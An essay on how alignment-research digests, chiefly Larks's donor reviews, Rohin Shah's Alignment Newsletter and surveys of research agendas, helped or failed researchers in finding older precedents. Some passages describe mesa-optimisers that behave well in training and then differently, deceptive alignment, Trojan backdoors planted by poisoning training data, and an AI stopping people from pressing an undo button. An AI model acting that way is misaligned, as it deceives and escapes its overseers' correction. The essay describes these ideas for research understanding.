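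A similar case from 2021 is a paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In their model, a person cares about many features of the world, but the robot's goal includes only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, so the robot takes resources away from the ones its goal leaves out. This is close to Holmström and Milgrom's result about paying employees for only the measurable part of a job, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the economists' terms, "principal" for the person and "agent" for the robot. Larks summarised the mathematics clearly, but he mentioned only an "agent", a common word in AI, and never a principal. He also tagged the paper "AgentFoundations", so a reader who saw only his summary wouldn't have known to look in economics.

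Arranging the review by organisation caused omissions. A commenter asked why both the 2020 and 2021 reviews had left out infra-Bayesianism, a substantial research programme in agent foundations. It is a theory of agents that represent their uncertainty with sets of probability distributions instead of a single one. Larks replied that the work did seem to be affiliated with MIRI, so perhaps he should have included it. He had also warned readers that he concentrated on work relevant to donations and had missed a lot of good research on the Alignment Forum. Someone who posted there without belonging to an organisation was therefore more likely to be left out.

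Larks knew that his arrangement didn't suit every reader. To people who wanted to contribute technically, he recommended an overview by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, because it covered research from before 2019 and was organised by topic. The compilers of some later surveys contrasted their own work with Larks's.

### Economics and philosophy in the reviews

When Larks did bring in older ideas, they often came from economics and finance. In 2016, for example, he described logical induction, a MIRI model by Garrabrant and colleagues. In the model, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a mathematical statement turns out to be true, and a contract's price serves as the statement's probability. The prices must be ones that no trader with limited computing power can exploit indefinitely. Larks called the contracts "Arrow-Debreu securities", after Kenneth Arrow and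 Gérard Debreu, who developed the theory of such contracts in the 1950s. He cited neither economist, but a reader could find their work from the name.

He used economics more critically in 2021, when he reviewed a forum post by Andrew Critch about worlds with many powerful AI systems. In Critch's scenarios, competition pushes AI-run companies to give up more and more of what people care about, even if each system starts out aligned. The companies do extremely well and become too powerful to control, and humanity eventually dies out.

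Larks replied that standard microeconomics suggests nearly the opposite. Perfect competition, which forces every firm to be as efficient as possible, is very good for customers. A firm with no profit to spare couldn't afford to fortify itself against governments, and it would be foolish to antagonise its customers, who would by then be extremely rich. The best version of Critch's argument that Larks could construct was that the firms were exploiting insecure property rights. In that case, he suggested, the solution to AI alignment might be something like a carbon tax.

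The carbon tax is partly a joke, but it shows clearly where the disagreement lies. The economic argument holds only if firms respect property and pay for the damage they do. Critch was worried about firms powerful enough to do neither, so he could accept the argument and still deny that it applies. Economists have studied unpaid damage at least since 1920, when Arthur Pigou proposed taxing it. Larks again cited no economist, but a forum reader could now see that economists had already written about part of Critch's problem.

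Philosophy came into the reviews mainly through other people. In 2017 Larks judged that a MIRI paper on functional decision theory was mostly a new explanation of ideas that MIRI and LessWrong had already published, but noted no repetition of work from outside that community. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is used, including inside the mind of someone predicting the agent. Under causal decision theory, its main rival, an agent considers only what its action will cause.

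Two years later he reviewed criticisms of functional decision theory by two academic philosophers, Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill. Schwarz, who had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, argued among other things that the theory might be a special case of causal decision theory as some philosophers already understood it. Larks found most of the criticisms of the theory itself unconvincing. But he agreed that MIRI's researchers had not properly understood the academic work they were attacking, and he thought their secrecy had probably made their isolation from that work worse. He also noted in MIRI's favor that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a related paper by its researchers.

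This is the clearest case in which Larks told readers that philosophers might already have had an idea from agent foundations. The point reached him because Schwarz happened to make it in a blog post in December 2018, just inside the period covered by the 2019 edition. If Schwarz had made it in 2010, it would have fallen outside the review's scope.

### The paper that never used the word "mesa"

The reviews were better at connecting forum discussion with current academic work. In the 2021 edition, fourteen entries point to further discussion, and nine of those are about academic papers. Someone who found a difficult paper through Larks could often also find an informal explanation of it or an argument about it.

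One of the nine is *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. Hutter also co-wrote the IJCAI review with two others. According to Larks, an Alignment Forum post made it quite clear that the paper was about mesa-optimisers, but the paper never contained the string "mesa".

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" in 2019. Training searches for a system that scores well on some measure, and it may find one that itself looks for ways to achieve a goal. Such a system is a mesa-optimiser. A rough analogy is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans, who make their own plans and sometimes use contraception. The worry is that an AI system could pursue a goal that leads to good behaviour throughout training and very different behaviour afterwards.

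Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that learns by imitating a teacher. The agent keeps several plausible models of what the teacher would do, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, while another gives each 0.5. The agent then goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks the teacher with the remaining probability of 0.2. As it learns more, the models' predictions converge and it asks less often.

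This protects against a model that predicts the teacher well for a long time and then recommends something disastrous. If the plausible models also include an accurate one that gives the disastrous action a tiny probability, the agent will use that probability. Larks thought the paper was excellent, although he wasn't sure that an accurate model would be in the set to begin with.

Readers who know the forum term can easily see the connection to mesa-optimisers, because the treacherous model could be one. But a search of academic papers for "mesa-optimiser" would miss this paper, and an expert on imitation learning could read all of it without learning that the forum had been discussing the problem for two years. *Alignment Gaps* criticised forum writers for overlooking academic research that uses other terms. In this case, the researchers evidently knew both sets of terms but used only one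 in their paper.

Larks suspected that reviewers were responsible and called the paper a good example of the problems of academic research. But he listed it as a preprint, so the researchers may have avoided the word before any reviewer saw the paper, perhaps because they expected objections to forum jargon or found their own terms more precise. Either way, writing for an academic audience did not connect the paper to the forum discussion. Larks's entry did, but on forums that few experts on imitation learning would have been reading, so it helped forum readers find the paper but did little to bring the discussion to those experts.

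His own categories hid a similar connection. The same edition includes a paper by Jack Koch and colleagues, who trained agents that kept their skills in unfamiliar settings but used them to pursue the wrong goal. They called this a failure of "objective robustness", which is closely related to the worry about mesa-optimisers. Larks listed their paper under AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers, and tagged it "Robustness". He listed Cohen and colleagues' paper under Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and tagged it "IRL", for inverse reinforcement learning, so neither the sections nor the tags grouped the two papers together.

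### Poor research and the habit of ignoring it

Larks had a low opinion of peer review. From 2018 he included a section on poor-quality research, in which he wrote that growing respect and funding had attracted many new researchers and considerable weak work. He said that many papers amounted to "just use ML to learn ethics", and that peer review seemed extremely bad at stopping them. Seth Baum, who co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, disagreed in a comment on the 2019 edition. In his experience, work in good journals was significantly better than work outside them, and good journals filtered out bad or unoriginal research.

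Most scientists ignore weak papers, which takes little effort and offends nobody. Larks worried that this left every reader to discover each paper's faults alone. Several times he had seen people he respected take seriously work that he considered pointless. He had also heard convincing criticisms of work he admired, but only by chance. Even so, he said he was "somewhat selfishly conflict-averse" and would mostly ignore weak papers too.

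The same custom makes reinvention harder to correct. Researchers are embarrassed to be told that their main result appeared in an economics journal thirty years ago, even when nobody has done anything wrong, so a reviewer who wants to avoid conflict has a reason to leave the paper out or praise its exposition. Larks didn't follow the custom strictly. He criticised individual papers, sometimes sharply, but usually because an argument didn't work and seldom because someone had made it before.

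Alex Flint wrote a long response to the 2020 edition. He was deeply impressed that Larks had drawn general conclusions from so much reading, which he thought much harder than summarising it. (Shah was also impressed by its coverage, and called it a stark demonstration of how much his own newsletter left out.) Flint most wanted to see funding go to "depth", meaning technical work that really improves our understanding of how to build beneficial AI. He suspected that the papers in the review varied hugely in depth, and he knew of no quick way to tell which had it. Even with years of hindsight, he found it very difficult to say which research from 2012 or 2018 had mattered.

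Flint objected strongly to Larks's model of how the field would succeed. Larks expected researchers to attract newcomers by finding and solving interesting problems, and the newcomers to find and solve more. Flint thought such growth would, by default, make deep work harder, because most people can't ignore the noise around them. He compared the field to a large codebase, where adding lines usually makes it harder to build anything reliable. If he was right, growth also makes precedents harder to find, since researchers might need to check each new paper.

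One commenter thought Flint was exaggerating the problem. Someone at MIRI had told the commenter that he read almost none of other people's work, so extra papers made no difference to him. The commenter thought this was normal for people who do deep work. This is a second-hand remark about one unnamed researcher, but it suggests a limit to preventing reinvention with better summaries, because a researcher who doesn't read other people's papers is unlikely to read a yearly review of them.

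### Why Larks stopped

In the 2021 edition, Larks advertised for a research assistant. The field had grown and he had less free time, so he was spending more of it collecting scattered information and less on analysis. Finding a precedent depends on the analysis, because someone has to consider what other work a result resembles.

Larks announced in 2022 that he would not write a seventh review, and invited someone else to take over. The work was very time-consuming, and he had accumulated many conflicts of interest. He had also written the reviews partly to stay involved in the community, and he no longer needed them for that.

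His other reason was that small donors now had less use for the advice. He argued that if a large funder already supported an organisation, the funder would probably give less whenever a small donor gave more, so the donor's choice among such organisations hardly mattered. If the large funders had rejected an organisation, the small donor was probably wrong to like it. And if they had never heard of it, Larks probably couldn't help either. One commenter replied that the large funders might also read the review and change their minds.

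All of these reasons concern Larks's own circumstances or donors' needs. A good review would have been as useful in 2022 as in 2016 to graduate students checking whether an idea was new, but Larks had never designed his reviews for them.

Larks later said he had never been sure how many people the reviews helped. They received many upvotes, but so did posts that took far less effort, and he had little other evidence. Some donors told him, occasionally years later, that a review had helped them. The highlight was probably a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Larks heard about it only long afterwards, and he didn't know of anything Suleyman had done as a result.

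## The Alignment Newsletter, 2018 to 2022

Rohin Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter* (2018) as a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and continued it after moving to DeepMind. It ran to 173 numbered issues. Larks published once a year for donors, usually after researchers had finished the work he described. Shah wrote for researchers and tried to publish every week, so a reader who learned that another group had solved the same problem could still change their plans.

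### How Shah and his contributors wrote it

The idea came from a CHAI seminar, where someone suggested that members take turns finding new papers and sending them round. Shah already kept similar notes, so he offered to do it alone. He tested the format inside CHAI for almost two months and sent the first public issue on 9 April 2018. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he recalled that at first he only wanted to help technical safety researchers decide what to read each week. Later he made some summaries detailed enough to read instead of the original.

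Most entries had a summary followed by a separate opinion. Shah tried to include in the summary only what the work's author would agree with, and he often let the author check it. He could disagree in the opinion. He thought opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature, because researchers tend to overrate their own results and a reader who had no part in the work can put those results in context.

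Such a reader can also point out that a result is old, but Shah had decided not to publish strong criticism. He expected that, about nine times out of ten, talking to the author would improve his opinion of a paper he disliked. He also worried about information cascades, in which people become too sure of a belief because everyone around them holds it. He put his harsher remarks in a private edition for CHAI. If he ever thought someone had merely repeated an old result, he may not have said so in the public edition.

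Subscribers could have made such corrections themselves. Shah posted every issue on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where an economist who recognised an old theorem could have commented. But apart from one colleague at CHAI, he heard from a reader about the content only once every three or four weeks.

Each issue took Shah about 15 hours. Richard Ngo began contributing summaries in September 2018, and Dan Hendrycks joined soon after to cover robustness and uncertainty. In *Alignment Newsletter #28* (2018), for example, Hendrycks summarised a paper by Justin Gilmer, George Dahl and colleagues, who argued that much research on adversarial examples assumed unrealistic attackers. This was useful work from mainstream machine learning that Shah would have had less time to cover alone.

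CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported that the newsletter had eight active summarisers by September 2019. All of them could choose to be paid, and Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. In April 2021 Shah had nine possible contributors, but more than half had stopped writing and he was again producing most of the content.

### The spreadsheet

Shah said he maintained a giant public spreadsheet of alignment papers and incidentally emailed out a list of changes, and he told readers to stop thinking of him as someone who summarised papers every week. The spreadsheet contained everything from the newsletter, plus a few other papers.

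Shah suggested several ways to use it. Someone writing a literature review could pick the relevant categories and read the summaries before choosing papers. Someone who came across a new paper could look up his opinion of it. Someone with an interesting idea could search for related words to find other writing on the topic. He said this last use was best for non-academic ideas, and that Google Scholar was better for academic ones.

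This advice is sensible for writers who know which kind of idea they have, but someone who has just reinvented a theorem from economics doesn't know the idea is academic, and so has no particular reason to search Google Scholar.

Shah acknowledged that the spreadsheet also had no content from before 2018 and that he often left out good work on agent foundations because he found it hard to understand. So in its first year, it could help someone find a similar idea that a colleague had posted the previous summer, as long as the colleague had used similar words. It was a good index of recent work, and people who later built larger databases of the field reused its summaries.

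### One issue, from April 2020

Issue 94 covers nine pieces of research. Shah put a forum post by John Wentworth first, under "Highlights". Wentworth argued that as AI systems come to know almost everything, the main obstacle to using them will be telling them what to do. People and AI systems may use very different concepts, so someone has to translate between them. Shah liked this view but doubted that translation was the central problem. If it were, he would simply add an undo button, but an AI with a goal might stop people from pressing it.

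Shah listed a single forum post under "Agent foundations", with its title but no summary. The post, by Jessica Taylor, is about logical counterfactuals, which are questions about what would follow if a mathematical fact, such as the output of an agent's own program, were different.

The next three papers are about agents that learn from demonstrations. One contributor summarised a method for imitating an expert in a world with different physics, and noted that the researchers hadn't tested which parts of the method mattered. The other two papers are about a competition to train agents to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft, using limited computing power and a set of human demonstrations. No team found a diamond, though one team got as far as making an iron pickaxe.

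Shah then summarised a forum post by Jesse Clifton about two people who each build an AI to act for them. A game can have several equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. If each person builds an AI for a different equilibrium, the two AIs can do arbitrarily badly together. Clifton called this an equilibrium selection problem, as game theorists do. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had published a book-length theory of it in 1988. Shah mentioned neither, but a reader who searched for the term would have found their work.

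The next forum post, by a user called Sublation, applied two academic papers on openness in science to AI. The first models research as a race in which whoever makes a discovery first gets all the credit. If sharing results speeds everyone up equally, each group's chance of winning stays the same, and scientists do better if all share than if none do. If sharing would reduce one group's chance, that group has a reason to keep its results secret, and then so do the others. In the second paper, scientists get credit for each stage of a project when they publish it, which encourages them to publish early. Shah doubted that this applied to AI, where most of the profit comes from the last few stages.

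This is an inward connection, because forum readers learned about models that other scholars had built to explain science in general. Shah's summary describes both models well but doesn't name either paper or its authors, so a reader had to open Sublation's post to find them.

The last two entries are a forum post about interviews with researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI, and a research group's blog post about robots that learn to move by copying animals. The issue covers five forum posts, three papers and one blog post about a paper. Seven of the nine entries include an opinion.

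### Who read it

The newsletter had 889 subscribers after a year. Just over half typically opened an issue, and 10 to 15 per cent clicked on a link. Two years later it had 2,443 subscribers, of whom about 39 per cent opened an issue and 4 per cent clicked on a link.

The number of people opening each issue had therefore roughly doubled, from about 450 to about 950, but the number who clicked had hardly changed, going from somewhere between 90 and 130 to about 100. Shah thought longer summaries might have made the originals less necessary, and there were also fewer items to click on. The longer summaries saved readers time, but anyone who stopped there would miss the references to older work in the originals.

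It was hard to say who the subscribers were. In 2019 Shah estimated that only 100 to 200 researchers worked in technical safety, strategy and policy, so even if most of them had signed up, they would account for at most 200 subscribers. He looked up 25 subscribers at random and could place 20 of them. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in catastrophic risk from AI, and two more were AI researchers sympathetic to the concern. If the sample was typical, Shah was bringing forum posts to a couple of hundred researchers who might not otherwise have seen them. This may have done more to connect the field with outside researchers than a few citations in a conference paper, although nobody knows how many of them followed up what they read.

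In April 2021 Shah surveyed his readers and got 66 responses, at least one of them a duplicate. Readers rated the newsletter as a whole 4.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ordinary summaries scored 4.27, opinions 3.95, and the long issues devoted to a single topic scored lowest, at 3.88. When asked what the newsletter did for them, readers most often said it kept them up to date with the field, especially with articles that weren't on the Alignment Forum.

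That answer suggests that Shah was giving forum readers something they wouldn't have found otherwise. But fewer than 3 per cent of subscribers replied, and people who disliked the newsletter had probably unsubscribed or ignored the survey. Articles from outside the Alignment Forum also needn't be old or from another discipline, so most readers could have given the same answer if Shah had covered only that month's machine-learning papers.

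A second survey included people who didn't read the newsletter. In June and July 2022 the host of a podcast on AI risk research asked people which of 24 resources they had spent more than half an hour on, and how useful each had been on a scale from 0 to 4. The host published the average rating and the sum of the ratings for the most popular resources in each group. Shah divided the sum by the average to work out how many people had rated his newsletter.

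Among those who spent time solving alignment problems, the newsletter's ratings added up to 42 and averaged 2.6, so about 16 of the 51 people rated it. Among those paid to do technical alignment research, the ratings averaged 3.2, and their sum was at most 19, too low for the host to list, so at most 6 of the 30 people rated it. Shah said both figures felt low. He had mainly hoped that people working on alignment would use the newsletter to keep up with the field, and he took the result as evidence that they didn't. In 2019 he had assumed that nearly everyone in the field was reading it.

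Both fractions are probably too low, however. A fault in the survey destroyed the ratings of anyone who went back and changed an answer, so 139 people described themselves but only 99 left usable ratings. The totals of 30 and 51 seem to come from the 139, because the same list includes 109 people interested in alignment research, which is more than 99. If the fault affected every group equally, about 21 paid researchers and 36 people working on alignment problems left usable ratings. The newsletter would then have reached up to 28 per cent of the first group and about 44 per cent of the second.

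Shah advertised the survey in issue 172, which probably biased it in the other direction, since his readers were more likely than other people to take part. The high average among paid researchers comes from at most six people. The survey is decent evidence that many professionals didn't use the newsletter, but it can't give a precise share. The survey had no question about whether anyone had found earlier work through one of the resources, which is what matters for reinvention.

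### How the selection narrowed

In 2019 Shah expected to be overwhelmed by the growing amount of research. Two years later he was summarising fewer articles per issue, at greater length. He had moved from what he called "advertisements", which give the problem and the results so that readers can decide whether to read the paper, towards "explanations", which also give the main ideas behind the results.

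His views had also settled. Around the time of the first retrospective, he had worked on AI safety for about a year and a half and was still changing his mind every couple of months. By 2021 he had a fairly firm framework, and he chose articles partly by how well they agreed with it. He warned readers that the newsletter was no longer as good an overview of the field and that they shouldn't treat it as an evaluation of anyone's work. He said other researchers would probably have chosen quite different items, especially among academic articles.

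Shah used the most discretion in choosing academic papers because there were so many of them. He explained his policy in issue 149, in May 2021. He still tried to cover almost every good new paper or post directly about alignment. For work that was merely relevant to alignment, he chose papers by quickly guessing how exciting they would be, and he left out many good ones.

Most precedents are at best merely relevant to alignment. The hypothetical 1974 theorem about inspecting machines would have competed with thousands of machine-learning papers for Shah's attention, whereas he would have tried to cover a new forum post restating it for AI systems.

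Shah also wanted each article to present something conceptually new, by which he meant new to the newsletter. This was a reasonable way to avoid boring subscribers, but it meant that whichever he saw first, a reinvention or its precedent, would count as new. Once he had covered the forum post, the 1974 paper would not have qualified, even though it was published earlier. He described the policy as his current practice and not a commitment, so he could have made an exception, but the policy gave him no reason to.

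### Agent foundations

Shah's difficulty with agent foundations affected more than the spreadsheet. He listed Taylor's post without a summary, as he typically did with work he couldn't easily judge. When a reader asked in 2019 for periodic lists of the most important papers, Shah suggested using Larks's reviews to choose papers and the spreadsheet to read about them. He said one advantage was that Larks might include work on agent foundations that he himself had missed.

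He later gave the subject much more space, leading at least three issues with it in 2020 and 2021. Issue 127 covers Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's way of describing how a world can be divided into an agent and its environment. Issue 143 covers infra-Bayesianism, the research programme that Larks left out of two yearly reviews. Issue 163 covers finite factored sets, another theory of Garrabrant's.

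In the last of these, Shah explains that existing models of causal inference take a list of variables for granted. A researcher usually starts with variables such as rainfall and crop yield and asks which affects which. Garrabrant's theory also deals with the earlier step of dividing possible outcomes into variables. One possible division is into what the agent does and what the environment does, which links the theory to Cartesian frames. According to MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, Shah took more liberty than usual in interpreting the work and warned that Garrabrant might not agree.

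This kind of explanation helps a specialist from another field see whether they already know the idea. A statistician could read that paragraph and think of earlier work on choosing variables. But the explanation required a long issue on a single topic, the format readers rated lowest. After the 2021 survey, Shah said he would still write a long summary of something like a major forecasting report, but might write something shorter for infra-Bayesianism.

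### The review of 2018 and 2019

In January 2020 Shah published *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which brought much of the newsletter's material into one essay. He chose from about 500 articles and linked to more than 300. The review has a long version of about 8,300 words and a short one of about 1,600. Shah arranged it by the connections between ideas, rather than by organisation as Larks had done in his reviews, and named neither authors nor organisations so that readers would judge the arguments on their merits.

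This arrangement works well for recent ideas that resemble each other. One passage covers impact measures, penalties meant to stop an AI from changing the world more than its task requires. One proposal, relative reachability, penalises an agent for making some states of the world impossible to reach, as a robot does when it smashes a vase. Another, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. Shah reports that researchers later showed that the two use similar algorithms and differ mainly in what they measure. He also explains that debate and iterated amplification, two proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than people, are both meant to approximate the answer that an enormous tree of human reasoners would reach.

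The choice of links is less helpful. Shah typically linked to a blog post, and in several cases he left out a paper on the same work. He had long found blog posts easier to recommend. In *Alignment Newsletter #23* (2018), he highlighted a post about a paper he had covered in issue 16 because the post explained it so clearly. But blog posts often have few references, so readers who followed Shah's links got the clearer explanation without the related work section that papers usually include, which is the easiest route to older literature.

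The links go back only a few years. Shah put the year after any link from before 2018, except for older posts that the Alignment Forum had republished in a series. Of the nine links marked with a year, four are from 2017, two from 2016 and three from 2015, one of those with a question mark. All nine are about alignment. Everitt and colleagues had at least cited a few works from before 2000.

Older ideas usually appear in the text as names that Shah expects readers to recognise. For example, he mentions the "VNM theorem" without explaining that the letters stand for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the 1940s they showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few conditions acts as if maximising the average value of some numerical score. Shah argues that the theorem doesn't imply that an AI system will pursue goals in any dangerous sense, a useful correction to how some forum writers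 had used it. A newcomer could look up the name, but would have to find out alone what economists had said about the theorem in the seventy years after it was proved.

Leaving out authors' names made this worse in one case. Shah writes that one critic thought principal-agent problems with AI would cause only limited losses, and that several people disagreed. The critic was the economist Robin Hanson, who was relying on a large economic literature that Shah's sentence doesn't mention.

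Decision theory gets even less coverage. In the short version, Shah says there was work on it but he hadn't followed it very much. The long version lists posts with labels such as "pro CDT" and "anti FDT", for causal and functional decision theory, and gives a few reasons why people care about the subject. A list of labels can't convey a point like Schwarz's argument that functional decision theory might be a version of something philosophers already had. Larks, who did discuss it, had published his review for 2019 only weeks earlier.

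### Current papers and older literature

The newsletter was closely connected to current academic work. The table below counts the research items in one issue from each of its last three years, leaving out job advertisements and other news.

| Issue | Forum and personal blog posts | Papers | Research groups' blog posts about papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 (April 2020) | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 149 (May 2021) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
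| 173 (July 2022) | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 10 | 2 |

Twelve of the 20 items are papers or posts about papers, and most of these are ordinary machine-learning research. Three issues are too few to give a reliable proportion, and issue 173 is unusual because all five of its papers came from DeepMind, where Shah worked. Still, a forum reader who followed the newsletter would have seen a fair amount of academic research, with an explanation of why it might matter for alignment.

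All 20 items in the same issues had been public for less than eight months when Shah covered them. The oldest were three papers from December 2021, which he covered late because he had taken a long break. The background reading was recent too. The two papers that issue 94 recommends for understanding the imitation method first appeared in 2017.

Much of this comes from how Shah found articles. He used other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a tool for sorting new preprints, all of which favour recent work. In 2019, when Arxiv Sanity had almost stopped working for him, he said if the trouble continued he might summarise academic papers that interested him, whatever their date. He doesn't seem to have done this often.

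One reader of the retrospective on the EA Forum suggested that Shah cover material "that's not new but important" by using a new source on a topic to summarise the state of that topic, as academics do in the introduction to a paper. Shah replied that he had recently begun to do this occasionally. It suited his way of working, because he could keep following new publications and let someone else do the historical reading.

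From issue 54 onwards, Shah gave nearly every issue a descriptive title, and about six of those 120 titles point to economics, engineering or history. Issue 88, from early 2020, is about how the principal-agent literature relates to AI risk. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, a forum post from about the same time, explains that economists measure the principal's losses from an agency problem as "agency rents". Hanson had argued that one of Paul Christiano's scenarios for an AI catastrophe implied extremely high rents, and the post examines his claim that the literature is strong evidence against this. A month earlier, Shah had given Hanson's objection one unattributed sentence. Now he could direct readers to the economics behind it, because somebody had just written it up for the forum.

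Issue 112, from August 2020, drew on an older source, Nancy Leveson's 2011 book "Engineering a Safer World", and shared its title. Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, argues that accidents often happen even though every component works as designed, because nobody has controlled how the components interact. Her argument is closely relevant to AI systems that do exactly what their designers specified and still cause harm. The book draws on decades of safety engineering, a field in which few forum writers had any training. Shah could also have covered books on game theory or the philosophy of probability, but books take a long time to read, and he had an issue to send out most weeks.

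### The end of the newsletter

Shah sent nothing for several months in the first half of 2022. The newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers at the time, according to the EA Forum's page *Alignment Newsletter*. In issue 172, on 5 July, he apologised and said he had been very busy and a bit tired of writing the newsletter. He hoped to start again, though not every week. Issue 173 followed on 21 July and was the last. In early 2026 it was still the newest episode of *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, the audio version read by Robert Miles.

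Other people had already begun similar projects. Hendrycks, a former contributor to Shah's newsletter, started the ML Safety Newsletter in 2021, and another team announced the ML Safety Updates in October 2022. In 2025 the closest equivalents were Hendrycks's newsletter, by then published by the Center for AI Safety, and *AI Safety at the Frontier*, in which Johannes Gasteiger summarises notable papers each month. Both concentrate on recent machine-learning research, so a forum writer in agent foundations would find even less about older work in them than in Shah's newsletter.

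## Surveys of research agendas

A survey of research agendas starts from the people doing the research rather than from papers, as a literature review does. Its compilers ask what each group is trying to do, how it expects the work to make AI safer, how many people it has and who pays them. Everitt and colleagues' 2018 diagram of nine agendas has only the names of problems in its boxes. Newcomers looking for a supervisor, and funders who suspect that two groups are doing the same thing, also need the details about each group.

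A survey of research agendas can prevent some duplication that a newsletter can't, because it can lead a researcher to someone who has started on an idea but not yet published. It is less suited to finding older literature, such as a 1974 theorem about inspecting machines, because it covers current projects, staff and budgets.

### Who was doing what in 2022

Two forum writers, Thomas and Eli (2022), spent about 75 hours on *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* because they thought no good source on the subject existed. Thomas wrote about 85 per cent of the post, mostly while training under John Wentworth. They expected mistakes and hoped readers would correct them, citing Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one.

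Their main table has 24 rows. These four are typical, with the wording shortened:

| Group or project | Problem | Approach | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Many, including deception | Mathematical research on goals, agency and optimisation | 11 research staff, since about 2005 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Futures with vast suffering | Foundational game theory | 5 to 10 full-time staff, since before 2015 |
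| Selection theorems | Pointing an AI at objects in the world | Theorems based on natural abstractions | About 2 people, since about August 2019 |
| OpenAI | Supervising very capable systems | Training on human feedback, then automating alignment research | 30 alignment researchers, since December 2015 |

At least nine of the 24 groups and projects had started since the beginning of 2021, so even an insider could easily have lost track. But these dates are when the groups formed, which may be long after someone first had their main ideas. Game theory, for instance, is decades older than the Center on Long-Term Risk.

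Thomas and Eli said they didn't know most of the academic work on alignment and had included only a few academics. Four rows cover university labs under the names of the researchers who run them. The post also lists six earlier overviews, by Neel Nanda, Evan Hubinger, Larks, Nate Soares, Andrew Critch and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. All six came from people in or close to the alignment community. The list omits the IJCAI review, which academics were more likely to have seen.

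Thomas and Eli described the work and gave their opinions of it. Thomas put the chance that decision theory and similar mathematics would help to align AGI below 10 per cent, and Eli was sceptical for similar reasons. Their opinions are useful to a student who wants a frank view. But people who think a subject is unlikely to matter have little reason to find out what philosophers have already said about it.

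They did sometimes connect forum ideas to current academic work. One entry describes a contest to detect Trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a neural network misbehave on a few special inputs. An attacker might plant one by corrupting 300 of 3 million training examples. Thomas explained that Trojans resemble deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well almost all the time and then turns on its users. This gave forum readers worried about deceptive alignment a related body of research they could search for.

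### The Shallow Review

In 2023 Gavin Leech and colleagues began a larger series with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*. Leech complained that existing maps of the field were mostly too old and that it had "nearly no ratchet", meaning that researchers had no shared knowledge of which projects others had abandoned or renamed, or of how the projects related to one another. He called the post mostly "just a big index" and made it long so that readers could search it for a word.

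For each agenda, Leech and colleagues tried to fill in the same fields:

- a one-sentence summary
- a theory of change, meaning the steps by which the work should lead to safer AI
- some names, and an estimate of the number of full-time staff
- some of that year's outputs
- published critiques
- funders and resources.

The entries vary widely in scale. One describes a single researcher with $33,200 who was studying how to stop an AI from making self-fulfilling predictions. Another describes OpenAI's Superalignment team, with perhaps 30 people and about $100 million of computing power. Leech also gave each entry a field for five criteria by which the alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky judged projects, such as whether the people in charge were trustworthy. He put only a question mark in each of these fields, to remind readers how little the groups knew about one another.

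Leech said that his survey, unlike Larks's reviews, wasn't primarily meant to direct donations. He could therefore sort by agenda instead of by organisation, and he included some work that Larks had missed. He gave Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism, its own entry, although he estimated that only two people were working on it.

Leech included an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently been working on it. He didn't seek out academics and ordinary labs whose work he considered relevant but who didn't describe it as alignment. These two choices exclude most precedents. The first also excludes abandoned agendas, which may contain the community's own precedents. In a footnote, Leech wrote that the live agendas had turned over completely in five years, unless one grouped them under very vague headings. If that happens again, someone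 in 2028 could unknowingly revive an idea from 2020 that no current list of live agendas mentions, and the old editions would be more useful than the new one.

### From 200 links to 800

The first edition had about 200 links. The second, by technicalities (Leech's forum name), Stag and colleagues (2024), came out on 29 December 2024 with about 300. They spent about an hour on each entry. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,000 for the update.

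This time they searched conferences and preprints for work that didn't appear on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. They had trouble finding it, partly because some alignment research had become mainstream. They gave the example of a safety paper from a language-processing conference that cited only the leading AI companies. Someone compiling a survey by following references from forum posts would never have found it.

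*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), from Leech's research company Arb Research, is the third edition. It covers the year to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. Its compilers spent about two hours on each of roughly 70 agendas and included about 800 links, partly because the field had grown and partly because they had looked harder.

According to the project's *Methodology* page, the team collected every new preprint that contained "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, along with the papers of about 120 safety researchers. They included "steerability" because some academics use it for a similar idea. They also collected all Alignment Forum posts, LessWrong posts about AI, and links from four newsletters and blogs. This produced about 3,300 candidates.

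The team used language models to discard irrelevant links and assign the rest to agendas. The models made systematic omissions, so people checked and reclassified the filtered links by hand. The team also used a model to revise the categories to fit the papers, but the results weren't very good. Ten friends read the draft, which was about 80 pages long, and the team asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

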